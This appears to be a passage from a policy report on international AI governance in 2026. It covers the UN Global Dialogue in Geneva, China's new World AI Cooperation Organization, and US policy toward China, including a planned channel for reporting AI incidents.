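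Much of the plenary consisted of short speeches. Individual states had three minutes and groups of states had five, after which the microphone switched off. The timer cut off both the Group of 77 and the United States. On the second day the chairs apologised to the delegations that had not been able to speak at all. In April, Global Partners Digital (2026) and five other civil society groups had warned against one-way speeches and asked for direct exchanges and a tight agenda that included "red lines" for unacceptable uses of AI.

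The smaller sessions went into more detail, particularly about interoperability, the idea that countries can keep different rules and still recognise one another's tests and documents. The United Nations transcript *Thematic discussion 3* records a proposal by Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, for a minimum to reach before the 2027 meeting: common terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and methods for testing models in many languages. Countries could later work towards recognising one another's audits.

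A representative of the Indian technology company Infosys said even this would be difficult, because his company had tried and failed to use AI to match up the requirements of different rulebooks. Transparency, for example, has roughly the same purpose everywhere, but in his account an ISO standard requires a model that people can explain, while the EU AI Act requires evidence such as system logs, so a company could satisfy one and fail the other. Yoichi Iida, a Japanese government adviser, was more hopeful. His team had compared the G7's Hiroshima framework with that of the Southeast Asian group ASEAN and found many more common points than gaps.

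### Who mentioned human rights

Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, writing for EJIL: Talk! in October 2026, searched the delegations' statements for a shared understanding on which the Dialogue could build. They did not find one in human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights, but Türkiye, Japan, the Group of 77 and China, and the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building (a coalition that China promotes) left them out. They concluded that states are divided over whether the world needs an approach to AI based on human rights.

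The division is less clear in other speeches from the two days. The second day's speeches appear in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, which is also an automatic transcript.

| Speaker | On human rights | Main request or offer |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China | No mention | Permanent support for capacity, voluntary financing, technology transfer |
| Group of Friends | No mention | An equal right of all countries to develop AI; no unlawful economic measures |
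| China | No mention | Open-source AI; the UN as the main channel |
| United States | No mention | Voluntary cooperation with industry; spread of American AI |
| United Kingdom | No mention | Shared evidence, principles for trustworthy AI, practical help |
| European Union | The basis of its approach | Responsible innovation under risk-based rules |
| Netherlands | Part of the shared legal foundation | Rules that work together across borders |
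| India | One of its founding principles | Closing gaps in capacity |
| Indonesia | At the heart of AI governance | Computing, finance and AI in local languages |
| Eswatini | A standard that algorithms must meet | Enforceable rules and accessible remedies |

The Group of 77's silence on human rights is poor evidence of what its members think. Botswana, El Salvador, Eswatini, Guatemala, India, Indonesia, Mozambique, Qatar and Somalia all belong to the group, and all raised human rights when they spoke for themselves. The diplomat who read out the group's statement came from Uruguay, whose own statement is one of three that Ayalew and colleagues single out for grounding AI in human rights law. Well over a hundred governments negotiate the group's common text, and a text negotiated that way tends to keep what every member wants, which in this case was access.

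Western governments also often failed to mention human rights. Britain's minister did not mention them, although Britain has signed the Framework Convention. Germany's minister spoke only of "human values", though he also endorsed the EU's statement. Mentioning human rights can reveal as little about a government's position as omitting them. India's minister said the New Delhi summit had reflected principles including human rights, but that summit's declaration never refers to them.

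The remarks about remedies may be more revealing, because providing remedies places a burden on governments. Eswatini's prime minister called voluntary principles insufficient and asked for auditable rules and accessible remedies. Lesotho endorsed the Group of 77's statement and called for human oversight and redress wherever AI affects fundamental rights or public services. Estonia's president wanted officials and companies to be able to explain AI-supported decisions that affect people's rights. These small countries came closer than most larger ones to describing what a person refused a loan needs.

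Ayalew and colleagues are right that human rights did not unite the meeting, though the disagreement seems to be mainly about priority. Few of the delegations objected to human rights, but many wanted computing power and trained officials first, which Indonesia's minister summed up as "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister said that countries without the money to meet high standards have to accept unacceptable risks or be left behind.

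Delegations in Geneva also used the word "right" in two ways. The EU meant rights that people hold and can use against companies and governments. The Group of Friends and China meant the equal right of countries to develop AI. The Group of Friends added that each country should choose a path that protects its sovereignty and security. A government can have the right to develop AI and still deny its citizens the rights the EU described.

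### Washington and Beijing

Bogantes Zamora told her session that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Neither the American nor the Chinese delegation mentioned human rights, although each country had led a 2024 UN resolution that did. Speakers had only three minutes, so the omission does not prove that either government has changed its position. Still, the countries with the most influence over developers left the subject to others.

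The American representative spoke mostly about adoption. She argued that governments know much less than companies about where AI is heading, so voluntary cooperation between the two is the only approach to AI security that can keep up. The administration was working with Congress on a national framework to protect children, prevent censorship and respect intellectual property. She offered partner countries the "full AI stack", meaning American technology from chips to applications, and presented this as an opportunity for bilateral diplomacy. She did not mention the UN, the Panel or the Dialogue in the time she had. This fits Washington's rejection of global AI governance, though the United States did attend.

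China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, supported the UN as the main channel for AI governance. He presented Chinese open-source models, such as DeepSeek's, as a shared asset that had made AI cheaper for everyone. He also invited delegates to a conference in Shanghai later that month, where China was preparing to launch WAICO. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports similar remarks by Ambassador Jia Guide, who defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its own AI products without having to take sides.

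Both governments were offering technology to other countries, and each would gain customers and influence if those countries accepted. The Group of Friends' statement also urged states to avoid unilateral economic measures that break international law. It named no country, but the passage was probably aimed at American sanctions and export controls.

China gives up little by supporting the UN while the UN cannot bind anyone. Its delegation did not propose giving the Dialogue any power over developers. A few smaller states were more ambitious. Luxembourg's prime minister said governments must be ready to adopt binding international rules wherever voluntary principles fall short, and Bahrain reported it was leading exploratory work towards a study of a global AI treaty.

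### From a summary to a negotiated text

The first two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging. They found that AI holds promise if governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access, that gaps in infrastructure and skills determine which countries benefit, and that nobody can govern AI alone. The fourth area was human rights, particularly the protection of children, which "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle".

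That wording is weaker than the language of the American-led resolution of March 2024, in which the Assembly emphasised that states must respect these rights. A government that only has to consider a right can still decide against it. Child protection was easier to agree on, and speakers from countries as different as France, Iraq and Pakistan supported it.

The summary was the co-chairs' own account, so no government had to approve its wording. The next stage will be harder because governments must reach agreement. On 16 October 2026, the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as the new co-chairs. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that they must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for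 international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Panel will present its next annual report there and has already begun to publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. The co-chairs might use these briefs to start negotiations from evidence that 40 experts from different regions have accepted. But a finding that safety tests are unreliable, for example, does not settle who should pay for better tests or whether a developer has to take them.

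The first co-chairs acknowledged that governments still disagree about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Human rights will be an early difficulty. In Geneva, the EU made them the basis of its approach and the Group of 77 left them out. Both statements could go into the record, but a common text needs a single wording. The negotiators could reuse the language of the 2024 resolutions, which the whole Assembly accepted, but the current American administration may not want to repeat what its predecessor wrote.

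### The case for a forum that decides nothing

Before the Geneva meeting, Camelli and de Mooij argued in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that the UN has to lead on global AI governance. After the meeting, de Mooij identified the central weakness in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026): including every country on formally equal terms gives the UN its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum all countries will accept.

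Sceptics can point out that two days of meetings and months of consultations produced a summary that hardly any government would disagree with. The UN also has trouble coordinating its own work. In a survey that officials presented in Geneva, only 87 of 623 AI initiatives across 66 UN bodies involved more than one body. An annual forum may just add another initiative, and it allows governments to appear active while they put off harder choices.

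The best reply is that many countries have no other forum for discussing AI governance. Bogantes Zamora cited the Panel's assessment that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, play no meaningful part in the main international discussions. The G7 and the network of safety institutes will not admit most of them soon. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs as an attempt to shift these discussions away from the Western governments that usually dominate them. For a country with no institute of its own, the Panel's report may also be the only assessment of AI that does not come from a company or a foreign government.

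How useful the UN process is depends on the task. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, said in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that the developers of the most advanced models are basically concentrated in two countries. If the aim is to stop a dangerous release, an agreement among the other 191 UN members would achieve little without the United States and China, and those two could act without the rest.

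Universal membership is more useful for standard documents, incident reports and tests in neglected languages, because these become more valuable as more countries adopt them. A regulator in a small country can't change how a foreign company builds a credit-scoring system, but if countries used the same form of documentation, the regulator could at least read what the company had told regulators elsewhere and might learn why the system keeps refusing local borrowers.

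Ayalew and colleagues think that access to technology and the ability to govern it is the subject on which the Dialogue could deliver actual commitments. The proposed Global Fund for AI would test this. Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported it in Geneva, and Senegal welcomed it on behalf of a network of AI training centres in more than a dozen countries. The Group of 77 asked only for voluntary financing, so rich states can support the fund without contributing to it.

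Even a well-funded programme could fail if it paid for the wrong things. A speaker from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a charity, asked who could still run a health ministry's AI model after its grant ended. If foreign companies owned both the model and the servers, he said, donors would have bought access but no lasting capability.

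## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has responded to the shortage of AI in developing countries by founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, nine days after the UN's Global Dialogue ended in Geneva. Unlike the AI summits and the Dialogue, WAICO is based on a treaty, but the treaty seems to impose few obligations on its members. China, the first signatory to ratify it, did so only in November.

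### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, traces the idea to China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative combined respect for each state's sovereignty over its use of AI with a promise to develop AI as a global public good under the UN.

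Li left most practical details open. Xi Jinping took the proposal to a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November, and by June 2026 China was speeding up its preparations, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Yet no country had formally announced it would join until the signing, as TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* notes.

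Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and António Guterres attended for the UN. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), which brought the total to 37 signatories. By November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

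The figure of 38 counts signatures, because the ministry treats every state that signed as a founding member. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reported that China was the first member to ratify it and was still preparing the organisation for full operation. Negotiators can set the number of ratifications a treaty needs as low as they like, but most multilateral treaties need several, so the agreement was probably not yet in force.

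### What the agreement sets up

WAICO has a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. SESEC explains that the Council can create working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. Any state can join. The members had not yet decided who would lead the organisation when SESEC described it.

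The Council's voting rules and funding matter more than the names of its organs. If the Council decides by consensus, even a small member can block a technical standard. If votes are weighted by financial contributions, China would probably dominate. China has published little on either point. Veronika Blablová's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, reported that little was known about how WAICO would function or who would fund it.

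According to SESEC, the agreement gives WAICO three main tasks: building capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges; matching countries that need AI with suppliers; and supporting the UN, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, from India's World, also includes technical standards and interoperability in the mandate.

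These are tasks for the organisation, and none obliges a member to change its laws, test a model or compensate anyone. A treaty could do much more. A legal proposal on the Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, borrows WAICO's name for a body that would harmonise safety standards, monitor members' compliance and include experts and civil society in its work.

WAICO is independent of the UN, though its agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter. SESEC also reports that WAICO's principles include respect for national sovereignty and the diversity of civilisations. Under those principles, a government can accept training or software without accepting a foreign view of how it should treat its citizens. This makes WAICO easy to join, but would also make it hard for members to criticise each other's use of AI.

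Neither SESEC nor the Chinese foreign ministry mentions human rights when describing the agreement. This is weak evidence about the full text, because a summary may omit clauses. The purposes of the UN Charter include encouraging respect for human rights, but governments have drawn very different conclusions from it. The ministry does call the organisation "people-centered", but that phrase concerns who should benefit from AI and gives nobody a claim against a government or company.

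The members want to reduce risks and promote AI that is "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy". The practical meaning depends on whose idea of safety prevails. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, an American organisation, attended the conference and spoke to people close to China's regulators. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which he wrote with Paul Triolo and colleagues, says these contacts described safety mainly as security and control of information, and paid little attention to the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. A WAICO safety standard might therefore cover politically sensitive answers as well as dangerous ones. Chinese views may be shifting, however. Triolo, who also attended, heard a leading AI safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks on safety could have been the researcher's own.

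### What China is offering

Xi opened the conference the day after the signing and promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. India's World also lists regional cooperation centres with ASEAN, the African Union and the BRICS group of emerging economies, and more support for using Chinese AI applications abroad. Blablová mentions an AI weather warning system.

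China made these offers to developing countries in general, so a government may not need to join WAICO to benefit. The amount of training is also modest. If WAICO members took every place, each one other than China would get about 27 a year. That could greatly help a small regulator but would make little difference in Indonesia.

Some of this work began before WAICO. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) reports that China set up an AI centre for the BRICS countries in Shanghai in January 2025 and has another with Laos. Blablová thinks the new organisation mostly brings together activities that China already runs with individual countries. That could still be useful if it let a ministry in Lesotho or Togo find a course or a supplier without negotiating separately with Beijing. But most members have limited AI industries, so WAICO's matching service would probably lead them mainly to Chinese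 companies.

The most valuable part of the offer may be China's open-weight models, which WAICO doesn't control. Companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba release these models, which are cheap to run. India's World reports that use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, more than doubled to 25 trillion tokens (the chunks of text that models process) in the last week of June 2026. That was 78% more than for American models. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, but the figures suggest real demand for Chinese models that preceded the new organisation.

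This supply may not last. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, although company leaders told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing their models. In her contribution to CEIAS, the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that companies can't charge much for models that anyone can copy, and may run short of the money to keep improving them.

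Large amounts of computing power are harder still for China to provide than teachers or models. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories cannot get as many advanced chips as they want and train their best models largely on foreign hardware, which they access through partners abroad.

Training and models could help a member's bank regulator, but a refused borrower would still depend on domestic law for an explanation.

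### Who joined

SESEC lists the first 37 members, counting Russia under Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
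| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

A Chinese government-linked centre estimates that these countries contain nearly half of the world's land and people. More than a third of those people live in China. The members include several of America's adversaries and some of the world's most repressive governments. They also include large democracies such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but no major Western democracy.

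India also stayed out, although it sent officials to the conference. India's World attributes the decision to stay out to India's difficult relations with China and its worries about Chinese influence over critical technology. Indian companies use Chinese open models because they are cheap, so staying out of WAICO does not by itself reduce India's dependence on Chinese AI.

Support for WAICO is much narrower than support for the cause it serves. More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's 2024 resolution on building AI capacity, about four times as many as have joined the organisation. Unlike co-sponsoring a resolution, joining may cost money and annoy Washington, and WAICO was only a few months old in November. Basu observed in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the institutions that China was proposing. Some of them signed up to WAICO in July, but most still have not.

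### States that belong to both

Georgia has signed both WAICO's agreement and the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. It could probably honour both, because no known provision of WAICO's agreement forbids members from protecting people's rights. The two signatures also require little of Georgia so far. It has not ratified the Framework Convention, and its main duty under each treaty is to avoid defeating that treaty's purpose.

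Georgia signed the Framework Convention in September 2024 and WAICO's agreement almost two years later. In between, its government put off talks on joining the EU until the end of 2028. The later signature may reflect a change of direction, in which case Georgia would be an example of a state moving from one group towards the other. The two signatures therefore do not show that the government compared the treaties and found them compatible.

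Other members give better evidence that governments do not think they must choose between camps. Kenya helped found the network of AI safety institutes alongside the United States, Britain and the EU, then signed WAICO's agreement. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group linked to the OECD, whose closest counterpart for developing countries, in SESEC's view, is WAICO. Brazil is also working on an AI bill that borrows from European law.

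Indonesia, Mozambique and Lesotho all invoked human rights in their statements in Geneva, then signed WAICO's agreement within ten days. They may have wanted both Chinese training and European-style protections, or their ministers may have considered the human rights language routine. Either way, they evidently saw no contradiction that would stop them from signing.

Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues in his contribution to CEIAS that, by joining, Serbia has lent early legitimacy to an organisation whose purpose is to make China's alternative to rights-based governance seem normal. He calls this a wake-up call for Europe. On this view, WAICO can weaken human rights even if its members do not reject them, because officials who attend its courses and meetings will gradually come to treat its practices as the international standard.

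### Access and influence

The shortage of access is easy to document, and governments put it first. Across more than 1,500 submissions to the UN's Dialogue, governments gave priority to capacity, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Graylin. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" and had been making progress in Southeast Asia. In Pakistan, which is a founding member, Khalid's *Global South Pushes Digital Sovereignty via WAICO* (2026) welcomed the agreement as a claim to digital sovereignty.

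This shows that developing countries want what China has promised, not that WAICO works. The organisation has had too little time to deliver much. According to a commentary in Asia Times, the invitation to help write the rules is worth taking up, but Beijing should be judged by what it delivers.

The critics also rely mostly on intentions. Caster connects WAICO with China's wider campaign for "cyber sovereignty", under which states control information within their borders with little constraint from human rights law. Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree positions with other members and then promote them at the UN. He also warns that Chinese language models might censor topics such as the right to protest wherever the models are used. Developers can remove such limits from an open-weight model, but a ministry that rents a finished product may never notice them.

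WAICO's design partly supports the critics. SESEC's account lists only states and intergovernmental organisations as possible observers, whereas companies and civil society groups could attend the UN's Dialogue. Those groups are often the ones that raise individual cases of harm. The Council could still consult them through its working groups, but they would have no standing of their own.

Blablová thinks the debate gives too much weight to formal rules, and suggests that norms may spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through anything the Council adopts. If so, access and influence are hard to separate, because the same course or cloud contract provides both. A country that trains its engineers on one company's systems will find it expensive to switch, whatever the treaty's provisions on sovereignty. American technology creates the same dependence. Blablová also thinks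 WAICO could help by pressing for better testing, since studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

Graylin accepts much of the critics' account of China's motives but thinks WAICO's programme closely resembles the Global Fund for AI that Guterres has proposed. He therefore recommends that Western governments seek observer status, help develop its standards for evaluating models, and make its programmes work with the UN fund. This would be cheaper than building a rival organisation. If China refused to admit Western governments, or kept the technical work for its own companies, members such as Brazil and Kenya would have good reason to doubt China's promise of an organisation open to all.

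## United States policy and its talks with China

Since January 2025 the United States has opposed global institutions for governing AI and stayed out of WAICO. It promotes American technology abroad and relies largely on voluntary promises from its leading companies at home. In 2026 it reopened official talks with China about dangers that worry both governments. That September they agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how the warnings would work.

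### Exports instead of global rules

Within days of taking office, President Trump ordered his officials to plan how to keep America's lead in AI. The resulting plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), has a chapter on diplomacy and security. Its two main aims are to sell American AI to friendly countries and to keep China from getting the most advanced chips or influencing technical standards.

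In the plan, the administration complains that bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G7 have too often promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. It wants American diplomats to use their seats in these bodies to argue for rules that favour innovation and reflect American values, and does not propose to leave. The right the plan discusses most is free speech. For example, it wants federal agencies to buy language models only from developers that keep them free of ideological bias. That might protect users from slanted chatbots, but it gives people no legal claim when an automated system refuses them a loan.

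Trump signed an executive order on AI exports the same day. It lets groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular foreign markets. If the Commerce Department selects a package, the companies can get federal financing and diplomatic support. This is the policy behind the "full AI stack" that the American delegate advertised in Geneva. The administration argues that countries unable to buy American AI will turn to its rivals.

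At a UN Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally and govern it globally. Washington had already refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, and it later voted against the UN's Scientific Panel. But the day before Kratsios spoke, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the treaty banning biological weapons, using AI to check compliance. The administration apparently objects more to institutions that could constrain American companies than to cooperation it can lead. Its pressure on the EU over digital rules is consistent with this interpretation.

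Security became more prominent in American policy in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model publicly. In June, the administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) finds that these documents treat AI safety as a matter of national security and promote testing advanced models in close cooperation with companies.

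On 12 June the government also ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version that blocks sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from the public altogether, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). By mid-July the government had lifted its controls on Fable, but only approved American users could use the more capable Mythos 5. The US government rejects global governance of AI but can decide which American models people abroad may use, so a country that builds its public services on those models depends on decisions in which it has no say.

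### The Accord on Super Intelligence

The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for all AI, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for AI that would far exceed human abilities in almost everything. The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026) reports that Trump introduced the name at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the term but did not change the legal definition of AI. An American statement about "SI risks" may therefore concern today's chatbots and coding agents.

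On the same day, companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have common standards to check against.

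These dates make the Accord easier to monitor than most of the summit promises. Outside auditors might also provide the independent check that the Seoul commitments lacked, but each company hires its own auditor, and missing a deadline breaks no law. The Accord covers Google and Meta, which stayed out of the Paris declaration on AI safety that November. Users in other countries could benefit if the controls are good, although neither they nor their governments can enforce them.

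### From Geneva to Beijing

During the Biden administration, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, particularly its military uses. The United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the conversation's drift from the risks of AI to politics and trade.

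That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers only the decision, so AI could still help to detect an attack or advise the person deciding. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) warns that bringing AI into the military decisions of two nuclear powers creates new and possibly destabilising risks.

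Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants the United States and China to agree on more detailed red lines. He would also bring in Britain, France and Russia, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter's survey of Chinese opinion.

MacCarthy and Schonander see the nuclear statement as a model for later understandings. Neither president made his restraint conditional on the other's, and the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. This helps explain why agreement was possible, but it also suggests that the statement changed little. Each government promised something it already considered sensible, and neither can check that the other complies.

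The two governments then held no official talks on AI for more than two years. MacCarthy and Schonander identify Anthropic's announcement about Mythos as the turning point. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems, and the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a request for access from a Chinese think tank. American officials had their own reason to talk. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected Chinese models to have comparable abilities soon, and pointed out that people can use a dangerous model to do harm anywhere, wherever its developer is based.

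Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced there that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) also quotes him as calling it "of utmost importance" that America keep its lead. He thought China wanted to talk because of that lead.

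China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but said nothing about its scope. The American think tank CSIS observed in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that Washington had issued no similar statement. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they did not happen for four months.

Relations deteriorated in the meantime. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, and some in Washington suspected Chinese developers of copying capabilities from American models by training on their answers. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, which China's commerce ministry condemned. A Chinese government database then listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using it. Xiao, who also works at Tsinghua University, feared that such retaliation would undermine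 the dialogue before it began. She also criticised Beijing for publishing no agenda of its own, which let the Americans set most of the topics.

### A session within the trade talks

The first session finally took place in New York on 20 and 21 September 2026, as part of tariff negotiations. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang. The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate rather than as anything like a treaty.

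On 21 September Bessent claimed that China had already agreed to an "incident line". He also predicted further talks in Shenzhen about two months later, according to *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). China had not yet confirmed either statement. Three days later its commerce ministry described the session as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

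The trade talks were a convenient venue because they were in their eighth round and senior officials already knew each other. But the four lead negotiators were all economic or trade officials, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended that both governments pair senior officials with technical experts to avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks. A trade setting also makes it tempting to exchange a concession on safety for one on tariffs.

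Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Trump wrote in a post that he expected AI to be a major topic but wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The two governments nevertheless agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, create a communication channel for AI incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

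The two published versions, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China called it the "AI Dialogue" and promised the exchange "in November". According to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's version does not use the new term, but this has no practical effect because both governments mean AI in general.

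China's summary of the leaders' conversation adds that AI "must be kept under human control". Lonergan thinks this echoes the 2024 nuclear statement. The new wording is much broader because it covers all AI, but it is also vaguer. A nuclear launch is a single decision that one can assign to a person, whereas human control of a coding agent could mean that somebody approves every action, or only that somebody can switch it off.

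### What Shenzhen produced

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep humans in charge of decisions. He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel for serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

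Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not for AI specifically. Xinhua's account mentions neither the AI dialogue nor the incident channel.

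Trump told NBC that he and Xi both had a strong interest in SI and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He acknowledged they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The remarks quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describe only a shared opinion, though the article presents them as an agreement to establish guardrails. Trump also said that day he opposed strong regulation of SI and would not allow it.

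The meeting therefore produced two general statements in favour of safety but no published rule, threshold or timetable for AI. It is unclear whether the dialogue's promised November exchange took place, in Shenzhen or elsewhere. Two days before the summit, the governments had announced no separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials may have compared testing methods in private.

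The two countries had made more progress on trade. A joint Board of Trade, which also came out of the Beijing summit, first met by video on 13 November and was considering tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips and could help build trust. Ng expected the leaders to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

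### Following an alert through the channel

Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that some American commentators compare the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The governments have announced little except that the channel will exist, and experts have suggested some of the missing details.

| Question | Announced so far | Suggested by experts |
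|---|---|---|
| Who sends an alert? | Either government, about its own models; no named office | Emergency contact points in the relevant agencies (Xiao) |
| What counts as serious? | A national security event, in the first American proposal; no later definition | Unexpected behaviour by advanced models, major cyber incidents, failures in critical infrastructure, software flaws (Xiao) |
| How fast? | Promptly; no time limit | No specific limit |
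| What happens next? | Undecided | A common understanding of how to respond (Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes) |

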